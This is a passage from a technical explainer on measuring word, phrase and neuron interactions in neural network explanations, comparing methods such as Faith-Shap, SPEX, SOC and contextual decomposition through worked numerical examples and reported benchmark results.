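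To check the scores against the model, the researchers also deleted words one at a time, trying either to lower the target class's logit as quickly as possible or to keep it high for as long as possible. They measured the area under the resulting curve on 170 treebank texts and 97 longer reviews. PredDiff here is a form of occlusion for single words.

| Method | Treebank, aiming low | Treebank, aiming high | Reviews, aiming low | Reviews, aiming high |
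|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic XAI | −0.39 | 6.71 | −5.42 | 6.16 |
| LRP | 0.14 | 6.49 | −4.78 | 5.47 |
| PredDiff | 0.42 | 6.62 | −4.52 | 5.40 |
| Random order | 3.91 | 3.65 | 0.27 | 0.23 |

Symbolic XAI was best in every column, and also when the researchers added words instead of removing them. It chose each word by the joint relevance of the words that would remain, while the other methods ranked all the words once at the start. This difference is fair to LRP, because its scores are additive, and rescoring the words after each deletion without rerunning the model would give the same order. The advantage over LRP therefore suggests that the walks contain information about how the model behaves on shorter texts. The comparison with PredDiff is less fair, because occlusion could also have scored the remaining groups.

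However, single-word scores already gave most of the improvement over a random order. On the treebank, LRP lowered the area from 3.91 to 0.14, and the walks lowered it by only another 0.53.

Schnake and colleagues also searched automatically for the query whose true/false values correlate best with the μ terms. They tried this on 36 sentences of the form "A but B", such as "Strange it is, but delightfully so." For this sentence, the best query required "delightfully" to be present and "Strange it is" to be absent. Overall, 83.9% of the best queries required words from the second half, and 93.5% excluded words from the first half.

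They concluded that the model ignores what comes before "but". When they gave it only the second half of 410 such sentences, accuracy fell only from 84.63% to 84.39%. But by their definition, the second half of each of these sentences has the same sentiment as the whole. A model that used both halves could also do well on the second half alone, so the result is consistent with their conclusion but doesn't confirm it.

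The framework also worked outside text. Using a network that predicts a molecule's energy, the researchers followed a hydrogen atom as it moved from one oxygen atom to another. The combined relevance of the hydrogen and each oxygen tracked a standard formula for the energy between two atoms, while the scores of the oxygen atoms alone did not. In a facial expression classifier, the joint relevance of everything except the mouth correlated with the model's output after the researchers painted over the mouth. This is a useful check on joint relevance because it compares the score with the model's output when the input is actually changed.

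### From words to neurons

A walk can also visit one neuron in each layer instead of one word or node. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework to Explain Neural Network*, use such walks to score any set of neurons, even one that spans several layers. They scale the relevances of all the walks to sum to 1. The scaled relevances follow the rules of probability, except that they can be negative.

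The joint relevance of a set of neurons is the total relevance of the walks that pass through the chosen neurons in each chosen layer. These walks can pass through any neurons in the other layers. Ordinary LRP is a special case that fixes only an input neuron and an output neuron. The joint relevance of a phrase is another, in which walks must stay within the phrase's positions in every layer.

This definition is additive within a layer but not across layers. Xiong and colleagues compare adding a neuron from a new layer to adding a condition to a joint probability, which lowers the probability. The group's score may also rise, because relevance can be negative. In the "not good" example, the walks that start at "good" sum to 0, but those that also pass through the hidden "good" sum to 1.

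They also define an additive alternative, which divides each walk's relevance equally among the neurons it visits. A set's score is then the sum of its members' shares. We can apply this to the example without rescaling, by treating each word's input and hidden positions as a set:

| | "not" | "good" | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint relevance | 0 | 1 | −2 | −3 |
| Additive relevance | −1.5 | −0.5 | −2 | 0 |

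Additive relevance lets us divide the whole output among parts of the network, such as circuits, without counting anything twice. Joint relevance measures what passes through several parts in turn, so Xiong and colleagues use it to study interactions.

Scaling the relevances matters when inputs enter the network at different depths. The researchers trained a recurrent network on sequences of 100 steps in which only step 80 determined the class. With scaling, step 80 received by far the highest relevance. Without it, relevance grew at every layer as it was passed backward, and the earliest steps received very large scores.

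Their main experiments used VGG-16, the image classifier from the tests of contextual decomposition. They looked for pairs of channels in two layers with high joint relevance. A channel is a set of neurons that detect the same feature at different places in the image. For a photograph of a bird, the highest-scoring pair highlighted the head. For whales it highlighted the fins, and for a tench, a freshwater fish, the body. The ordinary LRP heat maps did not separate these features.

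To test the scores, they switched off the sets of neurons A and B and measured the joint contribution:

f − f(without A) − f(without B) + f(without A and B)

The table shows how well each method's scores correlated with this quantity. It includes results for a small handwritten-digit network, tested with neurons from two and three layers, and for VGG-16 on 100 images, tested with channels and with clusters of similar activations.

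| Method | Digits, two layers | Digits, three layers | VGG-16 channels | VGG-16 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint relevance | 0.947 | 0.447 | 0.528 | 0.399 |
| Sum of LRP scores | 0.457 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.332 |
| Occlusion of the whole set | 0.196 | 0.008 | 0.043 | 0.344 |
| Sum of activations | 0.151 | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.162 |

Joint relevance tracks these interactions well in the small network and moderately in VGG-16, and it needs no extra runs with neurons switched off. The large gaps between it and the other methods are less informative, because the joint contribution is an interaction and the other methods score the set as a whole. Occlusion would correlate perfectly if we scored A, B and the pair separately and subtracted the pair's score from the sum of A's and B's, because that difference is the joint contribution. On clusters, even occluding the whole set did nearly as well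 as joint relevance.

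## Scoring a group by the model's output on subsets of the input

Contextual decomposition and relevance walks both need access to a network's layers, and their scores depend on the rule used for each layer. The remaining approach runs the model on different subsets of the input and computes every score from the outputs alone, as Shapley values do for single words. Two models that give the same outputs on every subset therefore get the same scores, even if their internals differ. The approach also works on models that people can query but not inspect.

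### A phrase as a cooperative game

In game theory terms, the words are players, and the value of a group S, written v(S), is the model's output when only the words in S are present. Suppose a model returns 1 for "good", 2 for "very good", −2 for both "not good" and "not very good", and 0 for every other group, including the empty one.

The Möbius transform splits these outputs into one term for each group, which game theorists also call a Harsanyi dividend. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, define it as:

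m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T), summed over every group T inside S, including S itself

In practice, we start with the smallest groups and subtract from each output the terms we have already found.

| Group | v | Calculation | Möbius term |
|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "very good" | 2 | 2 − 1 | 1 |
| "not good" | −2 | −2 − 1 | −3 |
| "not very good" | −2 | −2 − (1 + 1 − 3) | −1 |
| "not", "very", "not very" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

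For a pair of words, the Möbius term equals the build-up interaction. The term for all three words is the model's output on them minus the terms for the single words and the pairs. "Very" adds 1 to "good" but nothing to "not good", so the three-word term is −1, which cancels the gain. The terms for all subsets of a group, including the group itself, sum to the model's output on that group. For the full phrase, that sum is −2.

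### Four scores for "very good"

The Möbius terms for "good" and "very good" involve only words in the phrase "very good", and they sum to 2. The terms −3 and −1 also involve "not", and the score of "very good" depends on how much of these two terms we include in it.

| Method | Share of −3 | Share of −1 | Score of "very good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build-up | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Merged player | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
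| Sum of Shapley values | 1/2 | 2/3 | −0.17 |
| Occlusion | 1 | 1 | −2 |

The merged-player score treats "very good" as a single player and computes its Shapley value. Adding the phrase first changes the output from 0 to 2, and adding it when "not" is already present changes the output from 0 to −2, so the score is the average, 0. In a longer text, the other words stay separate players, and we average over all the orders in which they and the phrase can be added.

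The separate Shapley values are −1.83 for "not", 0.17 for "very" and −0.33 for "good". The values for "very" and "good" add up to −0.17. This sum differs from the merged phrase's score only because of the three-word term. As separate players, "very" and "good" each get a third of that term, or two thirds in total, while the merged phrase gets half and "not" gets the other half.

Merging is therefore a poor way to detect interactions between two words. If two words interact only with each other, their merged score equals the sum of their Shapley values, however strong the interaction is. In this example, "very" and "good" have a Möbius term of 1, but the merged score exceeds the sum by only 0.17, and that difference comes from the term that includes "not".

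### Three interaction indices

An interaction index gives a number to each combination of words, usually up to a maximum size. The starting point is how much one word changes the effect of another in a given context T:

Δ(i, j) = v(T with both) − v(T with i) − v(T with j) + v(T)

For "not" and "good", this is −3 when "very" is absent and −2 − 0 − 2 + 0 = −4 when it is present. The Shapley interaction index, introduced by Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens in 1999, averages these values over contexts, using the same kind of weights as the Shapley value. The two contexts here have equal weight, so the index is −3.5.

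We can also calculate the index from the Möbius terms, using formulas that Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) list in *SPEX*. The Shapley interaction index of a group S is:

Σ m(T) / (|T| − |S| + 1), summed over every group T that contains S

For "not" and "good", this gives −3 − 1/2 = −3.5.

The Shapley-Taylor index, proposed by Mukund Sundararajan, Kedar Dhamdhere and Ashish Agarwal in 2020, requires a maximum group size. With a maximum of two, single words keep their Möbius terms, and the index divides the term of each larger group equally among the pairs inside it. Three words contain three pairs, so "not" and "good" get their own term plus a third of the three-word term, or −3 − 1/3 = −3.33.

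Faith-Shap also has a maximum size, but its scores are all fitted together so that their sums predict v as well as possible. Tsai and colleagues fit them by weighted least squares, with weights that reproduce the Shapley values when the maximum size is one. They require the prediction to be exact for the empty input and the complete input. The following table shows all three indices with a maximum size of two.

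| Index | "not" | "very" | "good" | "not" and "good" | "very" and "good" | "not" and "very" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | −1.83 | 0.17 | −0.33 | −3.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −5.50 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3.33 | 0.67 | −0.33 | −2 |
| Faith-Shap | 0.17 | 0.17 | 1.17 | −3.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −2 |

Faith-Shap and the Shapley interaction index agree on the pairs only because the example has three words. A pair's share of a four-word Möbius term is 1/3 under the Shapley interaction index, 0.3 under Faith-Shap and 1/6 under Shapley-Taylor.

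### Which requirements separate the indices

All three indices satisfy the same three axioms. If we add two models' outputs, their scores add too (linearity). Words that affect every group in the same way get the same scores (symmetry). A word that never changes the output has no interactions (dummy). Many other indices also satisfy these axioms, so at least one more axiom is needed to single out each index.

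The Shapley interaction index adds a recursive axiom. The interaction of "not" and "good" must equal the Shapley value of "good" when "not" is always present, minus its Shapley value when "not" is always absent. Those values are −2 and 1.5, which again gives −3.5. The index does not satisfy efficiency. The Shapley values of the single words sum to −2, the whole change in the output, so the total no longer equals that change once the pairs' scores are added.

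Shapley-Taylor satisfies efficiency, but it needs an axiom that assigns the effects of groups larger than the maximum size to groups of exactly the maximum size. Tsai and colleagues object that this favours the largest groups allowed and makes the scores at every size less useful. They prove that Faith-Shap is the only index that fits v in this least-squares sense and satisfies linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency.

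Predicting v from the scores shows the effect of the fit. The true output for "very good" is 2. Shapley-Taylor predicts 0 + 1 + 0.67 = 1.67, while Faith-Shap predicts 1.83. Across all the groups, Shapley-Taylor is exact for single words but off by 1/3 for each pair, and Faith-Shap is off by 1/6 for each single word and each pair. The total squared error is 1/3 for Shapley-Taylor and 1/6 for Faith-Shap.

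This is an advantage if we want a short summary that predicts the model's behaviour. It matters less if we want to know how much "not" changes "good" on average, which the Shapley interaction index measures directly. None of the pair scores measures the phrase as a whole. For example, the score of 0.5 for "very" and "good" leaves out what "good" contributes alone.

### Gradients and pairwise tests

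Integrated Hessians, a method by Joseph Janizek, Pascal Sturmfels and Su-In Lee, computes interactions by applying integrated gradients twice. In the two-word model g(1 − 3n), the integrated-gradients score of "good" is g(1 − 1.5n), which equals −0.5 when both words are present. Applying integrated gradients again to this formula attributes 0.25 to "good" itself and −0.75 to its interaction with "not". The score of "not", −1.5, splits equally between the word itself and the interaction, at −0.75 each.

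The interaction therefore totals −1.5, half of the Möbius term of −3. The other half stays in the two words' own scores. The method avoids running the model on many subsets, but it needs second derivatives, which are zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network, so Janizek and colleagues replace each ReLU with a smooth approximation.

Archipelago, the method that Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu propose in *How does this interaction affect me?*, uses only the model's outputs. It computes Δ for each pair of words twice, once with all the other words absent and once with all of them present, then averages the squares. For "not" and "good", this gives (9 + 16)/2 = 12.5. The other two pairs get 0.5 each. Archipelago then takes the strongest pairs, merges any that overlap into larger groups, and gives each group its build-up score. If we keep only the strongest pair, "not good" scores −2.

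For 100 words, this takes about 10,000 model calls. It can miss an interaction that appears only when some of the other words are present.

An earlier method, Mahé, trains a small neural network to imitate the model on altered versions of one input. *Can I trust you more?* (Tsang, Sun and colleagues, 2018) finds interactions by looking for inputs with strong connections to the same hidden unit in this network. Studying the imitation in detail takes little compute, and recent methods for language models use the same idea.

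### The cost of exact scores

An input of n words has 2ⁿ subsets, or about 10³⁰ for 100 words. Limiting the size of the interactions reduces the computation, but 100 words still contain about 75 million groups of five. Kang and colleagues put the practical limit of earlier interaction indices at about 20 inputs.

Researchers assume that interactions are sparse, meaning that nearly all are close to zero. According to *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026), this should hold if the model does not rely on interactions among very many inputs and its average output does not fall too sharply as more inputs are hidden. That paper and *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) both report sparse interactions in several language models.

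In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), the strongest 3% to 5% of interactions reproduced a model's output on every masked version of an input with little error. This supports sparsity for inputs with few enough parts to check every masked version. It does not show that the approach scales, because for an input with 20 parts, 3% of the 2²⁰ possible interactions is already more than 30,000.

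### Finding a few interactions among very many

SPEX looks for sparse interactions with a Fourier transform instead of the Möbius transform. A Möbius term for ten words adds and subtracts 1,024 outputs, so independent errors of about 0.1 in each output would produce an error of about 3.2 in the term. A Fourier coefficient averages outputs, which keeps errors small:

F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) · Σ (−1)^(number of words in both S and T) · v(S), summed over every group S

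The three-word example has eight coefficients. The coefficient for "not" is 0.875, and the coefficient for the pair "not" and "good" is −0.875. The other six are each 0.125 or −0.125. Keeping only the two large ones gives an approximation that equals 1.75 for "good" and "very good", −1.75 for "not good" and "not very good", and 0 for the other four subsets.

Kang and colleagues measure such an approximation v̂ by its faithfulness:

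R² = 1 − Σ (v̂(S) − v(S))² / Σ (v(S) − average of v)²

A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means prediction no better than always guessing the average. In this example, the two coefficients reach 0.94, while the best additive approximation, with one number per word plus a constant, reaches 0.50.

For long inputs, computing every coefficient is impossible, so SPEX finds the large ones in three steps:

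1. Run the model on a planned set of masked inputs. Their outputs give sums of coefficients, called bins, and because few coefficients are large, many bins contain only one large coefficient.
2. Repeat the runs with certain words switched between present and absent. Each switch flips a coefficient's sign if it affects an odd number of the words in that coefficient's group. The pattern of signs identifies the group, and an error-correcting code from digital communications allows for noise in the pattern.
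3. Subtract the coefficients found so far from the other bins, which may leave a single large coefficient in some of them, and repeat.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews with DistilBERT, a small language model trained to classify sentiment. They measured faithfulness on 10,000 random masks per review and compared SPEX with additive methods such as LIME, which fits a weighted sum of the words to the model's outputs.

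| Words in the review | Model calls | LIME | SPEX | Coefficients kept by SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 16,128–21,504 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 370 |
| 32–63 | 21,504–27,648 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 150 |
| 128–255 | 31,488–35,328 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 114 |
| 256–511 | 35,328–39,168 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 100 |
| 1,024–2,047 | about 43,000 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 82 |

The score of 1.00 for the shortest reviews is unsurprising, because an 11-word review has only 2,048 subsets and we could run the model on all of them. More impressively, about 80 coefficients predicted the model's output on reviews of more than 1,000 words better than a separate score for every word did.

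Kang and colleagues also tested a Llama model with three billion parameters on two question-answering datasets. On DROP, which requires counting and arithmetic, SPEX scored 0.67 for passages of 128–255 words. For passages of 256–511 words, it scored 0.48 and the best additive method scored 0.44. On HotpotQA, where the model must combine facts from several articles, SPEX scored 0.63 for inputs of 64–127 sentences and the best additive method scored 0.53. Faith-Banzhaf, which is similar to Faith-Shap but gives every subset equal weight, did slightly better than SPEX on HotpotQA inputs of 16–63 sentences, but it was too slow for longer ones.

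These scores describe reviews with about half their words deleted. Each random mask keeps each word with probability one half, so it almost always keeps between 450 and 550 words of a 1,000-word review. A high R² shows that the approximation works on these half-deleted reviews, but it is little evidence that the approximation works on the complete review with one phrase removed, or on the phrase alone, which are the cases that occlusion and build-up measure.

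In HotpotQA, people marked the sentences needed to answer each question. SPEX recovered more of these sentences than third-order Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf did, with fewer model calls. In one example with 128 sentences, its strongest three-way interaction consisted of exactly the three marked sentences. However, *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that the annotators marked a flat set of items, not combinations of them. The overlap therefore shows that SPEX found relevant sentences, but is weaker evidence that SPEX found the right interactions.

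Kang and colleagues found some evidence for SPEX's scores by removing a sentence from an altered trolley problem. In their version, a runaway trolley was heading away from five people, and pulling a lever might strain the reader, who had not yet stretched. Models had to say whether it was true that the reader should not pull the lever. The small Llama model was right only 11.8% of the time. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the last sentence, about the strain, even though that sentence should have made the question easier. Removing it raised accuracy to 20.8%.

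### Using fewer model calls

Tens of thousands of calls to explain one answer is too many for a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number by training an ensemble of decision trees to imitate the model. The method runs the model on randomly masked inputs, fits the trees to its outputs, and extracts the trees' Fourier coefficients. About 200 coefficients matched the faithfulness of the full set.

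They chose decision trees because large coefficients tended to be hierarchical. If a group had a large coefficient, the smaller groups left after removing one member usually did too. In tests on film reviews and image captions, this held for more than 80% of the smaller groups on average. Decision trees build up combinations one input at a time, so they learn this structure from relatively few examples.

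Some of this hierarchy comes from the Fourier transform itself. If an output changes only when two words are both present, the pair and each single word get coefficients of the same size. In the three-word example, "not" has a large coefficient even though the output for "not" alone and its Möbius term are both 0. The hierarchy helps the algorithm, but it does not show that the smaller groups have effects of their own.

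For n inputs, ProxySPEX uses between 2 and 8 times n·log₂(n) model calls. For 100 inputs, this is about 1,300 to 5,300 calls, whereas Butler and colleagues estimate that SPEX needs about 20,000 to find interactions among up to five of them. They report that ProxySPEX matches the faithfulness of SPEX with about a tenth of the calls, and improves on additive methods by roughly 15% to 25%. The tests covered reviews and passages of 256–512 words, question-answering inputs of 64–128 sentences, and image-caption pairs with 60–85 patches and words. The main text and appendix name different Llama models, so it is unclear which one produced the question-answering results.

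The trees did poorly in a simulation with ten random five-way interactions and no smaller ones. ProxySPEX would be a poor choice for a real model with this structure.

The players can also be parts of a network. Butler and colleagues treated 96 attention heads in a Llama model as players and measured its accuracy on history questions with different heads switched off. They chose better heads to keep with ProxySPEX than with an additive method. Even with the more efficient method, collecting 5,000 measurements took about two and a half hours on one high-end graphics processor.

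ProxySHAP also imitates the model with decision trees, but it adds a correction for their errors. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, use the linearity of the indices:

index of v = index of the trees + index of (v − the trees)

They compute the first part exactly and estimate the second from the same model calls. Across 54 datasets, including language tasks, ProxySHAP estimated the indices more accurately than ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, an earlier regression method. The correction becomes unreliable for larger interactions because the bound on its variance grows as nᵏ⁻¹ for interactions of size k. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 inputs, so for most texts the result depends on how well the trees approximate the model.

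### What counts as an absent word

The main objection to all these methods is that v(S) depends on what replaces the missing words. Tsai and colleagues note that there are many ways to define v, and their axioms apply only after someone has chosen one. SPEX replaces missing words with a token for unknown text and blurs missing image patches. The resulting inputs may be unlike anything the model saw in training, so its outputs on them may tell us little about how it processes normal text.

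In the three-word example, suppose a different replacement token makes the model return −1 instead of 0 for "not" and "not very", where "good" is hidden. The outputs for "good", "very good", "not good" and "not very good", the phrases a person might actually write, stay the same. But the Möbius term for "not" and "good" changes from −3 to −2, and the Shapley value of "not" changes from −1.83 to −2.33.

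Filling the gaps with realistic words makes the inputs more natural, but v(S) then depends on the source of those words as well as on the model. Training the model on masked inputs, so that gaps become familiar, can make its responses more sensible, but if the training changes the model, the scores describe the retrained model, not the original.

Larger units also reduce the problem. Removing a sentence from a HotpotQA article usually leaves readable text, whereas removing half the words from a review does not. However, scores for whole sentences can't show how "not" changes "good" within a sentence.

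A defender can also reply that the outputs on strange inputs are still facts about the model, and that other methods have the same difficulty. Integrated gradients needs a baseline, and in some networks contextual decomposition equals a build-up score with a zero baseline. Looking inside the network therefore doesn't always avoid the problem, but that doesn't justify treating one choice of v as the correct one. A sensible check is to repeat the calculation with several replacements. In the example, the interaction between "not" and "good" stays strongly negative with both replacements, so we can trust its sign more than its size.

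## What else moves the score: surrounding words and network design

Using a different token to replace the missing words can change a phrase's score, even if the phrase and the model stay the same. The score can also depend on the words around the phrase and on how the network arranges its calculation. Researchers disagree about whether a good score should depend on either.

### Should a phrase keep its score in another sentence?

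We find the interaction in "not good" by subtracting the scores of "not" and "good" from the score of the phrase. Jin and colleagues argue that this subtraction makes sense only if each word's score leaves out the effect of the other word. If the score of "good" already includes part of the effect of "not", the subtraction removes some of the interaction we are trying to measure.

They therefore require context independence. If a phrase p appears in two inputs, x and x̃, it must get the same score in both:

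score(p, x) = score(p, x̃)

Occlusion fails this requirement in the two-word model, because "good" scores −2 next to "not" and 1 without it. Shapley values also fail, because they give "good" −0.5 next to "not" and 1 without it. Build-up scores meet the requirement if the phrase's position in the text makes no difference, because they come from running the model on the phrase alone.

Contextual decomposition (CD) might seem to satisfy it as well, since β should contain only what the phrase contributes. But γ enters the formula for β whenever CD divides an activation. Suppose a tanh receives 1 from the phrase and has no bias. If the context sends 0, the phrase's share is tanh(1) = 0.762. If the context sends 2, the share is:

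½[tanh(1) − tanh(0)] + ½[tanh(3) − tanh(2)] = 0.396

The phrase sends the same signal in both cases, but its share has almost halved.

In the version of CD that Singh and colleagues use to build their trees, the surrounding words affect a phrase's score in a different way. The ReLU rule uses only β, but the method divides each bias between β and γ in proportion to their absolute values. If the phrase contributes 3 to a neuron with a bias of 2, its share becomes 4.5 when the context contributes −1, and 4 when the context contributes −3.

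Murdoch and colleagues criticized other methods for mixing information about the rest of the document into a phrase's score. CD removes the products of phrase and context, but these examples show that some of that information remains in the score.

The leak matters most when researchers use CD to measure interactions. Saphra and Lopez (2020), in *LSTMs Compose—and Learn—Bottom-Up*, studied how strongly an LSTM language model ties two groups of words together. They call their measure decompositional interdependence:

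DI(A, B) = ‖β(A and B) − β(A) − β(B)‖ / ‖β(A and B)‖

With CD's scores for the two-word model, "not" and "good" have a DI of |−2 − 0 − 1| / |−2| = 1.5. In ordinary English sentences, DI was generally lower for words that were grammatically farther apart, even among pairs the same number of words apart.

CD's two parts added up to the model's logits with an average error below 0.001%, but Saphra and Lopez point out that this check misses a more important error. If the phrase's part changes when the surrounding words do, CD has wrongly credited the phrase with some of its interaction with those words. This leakage could explain the trend in DI only if it also varied with grammatical distance. That seems less likely than a real effect of grammar, but the experiment does not rule it out.

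### Averaging over possible contexts

Jin and colleagues make a phrase's score less dependent on its sentence by averaging over other contexts the phrase could have. They take the phrase p, replace the N words around it with a new context c, and leave the remaining words r in place. The N-context independent importance of p is the average drop in the logit s when p is masked:

importance(p) = average over c of [s(p, c, r) − s(c, r)]

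To score "very" in "The film is very interesting" with N = 1, we would try different words on each side of it and measure the effect of masking "very" each time. If N is large enough to cover the whole sentence, none of the original context remains, and the score is the phrase's average effect over all texts that contain it.

Sampling and Occlusion (SOC) estimates this average directly. It draws contexts from a language model trained on the classifier's training data and computes an occlusion score in each one. Jin and colleagues used 20 samples of 10 neighbouring words in their main experiments. Each sample takes two runs of the classifier, so scoring all 210 phrases of a 20-word sentence would take 8,400 runs.

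They use a language model because most phrases are too rare to count directly. A long phrase may appear nowhere else in the training data. Its only context is then the original sentence, and the average becomes an ordinary occlusion score.

To apply SOC to the two-word model, let p be the probability that "not" precedes "good", and q the probability that "good" follows "not".

| Word removed | Neighbour | Probability | Drop in the logit |
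|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | "not" | p | −2 − 0 = −2 |
| "good" | none | 1 − p | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| "not" | "good" | q | −2 − 1 = −3 |
| "not" | none | 1 − q | 0 − 0 = 0 |

The average for "good" is −2p + (1 − p) = 1 − 3p, and the average for "not" is −3q. The phrase still scores −2 because it has no context in this model. The interaction is therefore:

−2 − (1 − 3p) − (−3q) = −3 + 3p + 3q

If the two words rarely occur together, the interaction is close to the build-up value of −3. With p = 0.05 and q = 0.1, for example, it is −2.55. If they always occur together, it is +3, the occlusion value. The interaction becomes positive when p + q exceeds 1, which could happen with words that rarely appear apart, such as "avant" and "garde".

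Jin and colleagues wanted the score of each part of a phrase to leave out the effect of the other part. SOC gives "good" the same score in every sentence of this model, but that score still includes some of the effect of "not", because the language model puts "not" back in front of "good" as often as people write it there.

Build-up scores would avoid this problem and meet both of Jin and colleagues' requirements, non-additivity and context independence. Jin and colleagues prefer not to rely on these scores because a fragment such as "good" may be unlike the classifier's training data. They illustrate the risk with a network deliberately trained to give the wrong answer for isolated words, which distorts build-up scores much more than SOC scores.

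SOC has a milder version of the same problem because it still replaces the phrase with padding tokens. Jin and colleagues suggest that the language model could fill in those positions too, though they found no evidence that this improves the scores. For long texts, they also suggest using Shapley values instead of occlusion inside each sampled context. Removing one phrase may barely change the prediction when several other words already support it, so occlusion would miss the phrase's contribution.

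### Sampling inside the network

Sampling and Contextual Decomposition (SCD) applies the same idea at every activation. If h is the input to an activation σ, and β is the part of h that comes from the phrase, the new part is:

β′ = average over sampled h of [σ(h) − σ(h − β)]

CD's original rule averages over two contexts, an empty one and the actual one. SCD instead averages over contexts sampled from the language model. In the tanh example, if the sampled contexts contribute 0 half the time and 2 the other half, the phrase's score is ½(0.762) + ½(0.031) = 0.396, whatever the current sentence contains.

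SCD also changes how CD handles products in an LSTM. For two quantities with parts β₁ + γ₁ and β₂ + γ₂, the phrase gets:

average of [(β₁ + γ₁)(β₂ + γ₂) − γ₁γ₂]

Multiplying this out gives β₁β₂ + β₁γ₂ + γ₁β₂, so the phrase's contribution now includes its products with the context, averaged over the sampled contexts, whereas original CD assigns these products to γ. In the two-word model g(1 − 3n), the gate for "good" averages 1 − 3p, so SCD gives "good" a score of 1 − 3p, as SOC does.

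In transformers, Jin and colleagues do not decompose the softmax. For short phrases, they also leave the normalizing factors of layer normalization undecomposed, which improved their results.

### The case for letting the sentence count

A local explanation is supposed to describe one prediction. Suppose a restaurant classifier gives "cold beer" a logit of 1 and "cold soup" a logit of −1, and that "cold" has no effect elsewhere. If the two phrases are equally common, SOC gives "cold" a score of 0 in both. Someone asking how "cold" affected the prediction for a complaint about soup would reasonably expect a negative score.

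Jin and colleagues concede that context independence turns the task into a global explanation problem, because their scores describe the model's average behaviour. But they argue that a tree of phrases can still explain a single prediction. "Cold" would score 0 at the bottom of the tree and "cold soup" would score −1 one level up, which shows that the combination produced the negative result. Their argument seems right for this purpose, but only if the tree is shown, because the word scores alone leave out the effect of combining the words.

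The argument for context independence also supports less than the full requirement. To measure the interaction between two words, we need to score each one without the other, but we can leave the rest of the sentence in place. The three-word model from the previous section returned 1 for "good", 2 for "very good", −2 for both "not good" and "not very good", and 0 for everything else. We can use it to measure how "very" and "good" interact in two ways:

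| Rest of the sentence | Interaction of "very" and "good" |
|---|---|
| "not" absent | 2 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 1 |
| "not" present | −2 − 0 − (−2) + 0 = 0 |

Both calculations score each word without its partner. The second correctly shows that "very" adds nothing to "good" in "not very good". Jin and colleagues extend the requirement to the entire context because any neighbouring phrase might merge next in a tree. That is a reason to want one score that works at every merge, but the second calculation is still meaningful.

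SOC and SCD scores also depend on the separate language model that supplies the probabilities p and q, so two people who explain the same classifier with different language models can get different scores for the same word. This dependence is appropriate when the question is how a word usually affects the classifier, because "usually" has to refer to some collection of texts. It is harder to justify when the goal is to describe one prediction.

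### Choosing who gets the shared products

The formula −3 + 3p + 3q applies to SOC and to any other method that gives "good" its own effect of 1. The model's output is g − 3ng, and these methods can differ in how much of the shared term, −3, they add to each word's score. If "good" gets a share s and "not" gets a share t, "good" scores 1 − 3s and "not" scores −3t. When the phrase scores −2, the interaction is −3 + 3s + 3t.

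| Method | Share for "good" | Share for "not" | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build-up, original CD | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Generalised CD, main setting | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley values | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| SOC, SCD | p | q | −3 + 3p + 3q |
| Occlusion | 1 | 1 | +3 |

Generalised CD, the extension by Jumelet and colleagues, gives "good" the whole shared term because "good" supplies the content. They also changed which products with biases count. Besides their main setting, they used one that excludes every product with a bias and another that scores only the gate biases. In the bias-only setting, all the words go to γ, but they can still control how the biases' contribution moves through the network.

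The researchers applied these settings to sentences such as "The boys near the car greet", in which a noun between the subject and the verb differs from the subject in number. They kept only the β part of the model's output, and the table shows how often it favoured the correct verb form.

| Subject | Full model | Subject, with bias products | Biases only | Subject, without bias products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
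| Singular | 87.2% | 90.3% | 98.8% | 60.5% |
| Plural | 92.0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The biases alone favour the singular almost every time. A plural subject easily outweighs them, while a singular subject does much worse once its products with the biases are removed. This is the evidence for the earlier conclusion that the singular is the model's default.

Some of these figures depend heavily on the order in which each activation is divided. When Jumelet and colleagues put the bias first, as Murdoch and colleagues had done, the last column fell from 60.5% to 14.3% for singular subjects and from 100% to 82.7% for plural ones. Guessing between the two verb forms would give 50%, so the singular result went from slightly better than chance to much worse. The broad conclusion about defaults survived, but someone looking only at singular subjects could have drawn opposite conclusions, depending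 on the order, about whether the subject's own contribution favoured the right verb form.

### The same outputs from a different network

Biases can also decide whether CD finds an interaction at all. The two-word model has so far mostly been a product, g(1 − 3n), for which CD gives an interaction of −3. We can get the same four outputs from a network with one ReLU:

f = g − 3 · ReLU(n + g − 1)

| Input | n + g − 1 | ReLU | f |
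|---|---|---|---|
| empty | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| "not" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "good" | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "not good" | 1 | 1 | 1 − 3 = −2 |

The hidden neuron adds the two words' inputs and has a bias of −1, so it becomes active only when both words are present. Its output weight of −3 therefore equals the interaction between them.

To score a group with CD, we split the neuron's input into β and γ, decide what to do with the bias, apply the ReLU to β, and multiply by −3. If the group contains "good", we also add the direct contribution of g, which is 1.

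Under the proportional rule of Singh and colleagues, β and γ each get half of the bias when we score "good", because both are 1.

- "good": β = 1 − ½ = ½, and the score is 1 − 3 · ½ = −0.5.
- "not": β = 1 − ½ = ½, and the score is −3 · ½ = −1.5.
- "not good": β = 2 − 1 = 1, and the score is 1 − 3 · 1 = −2.

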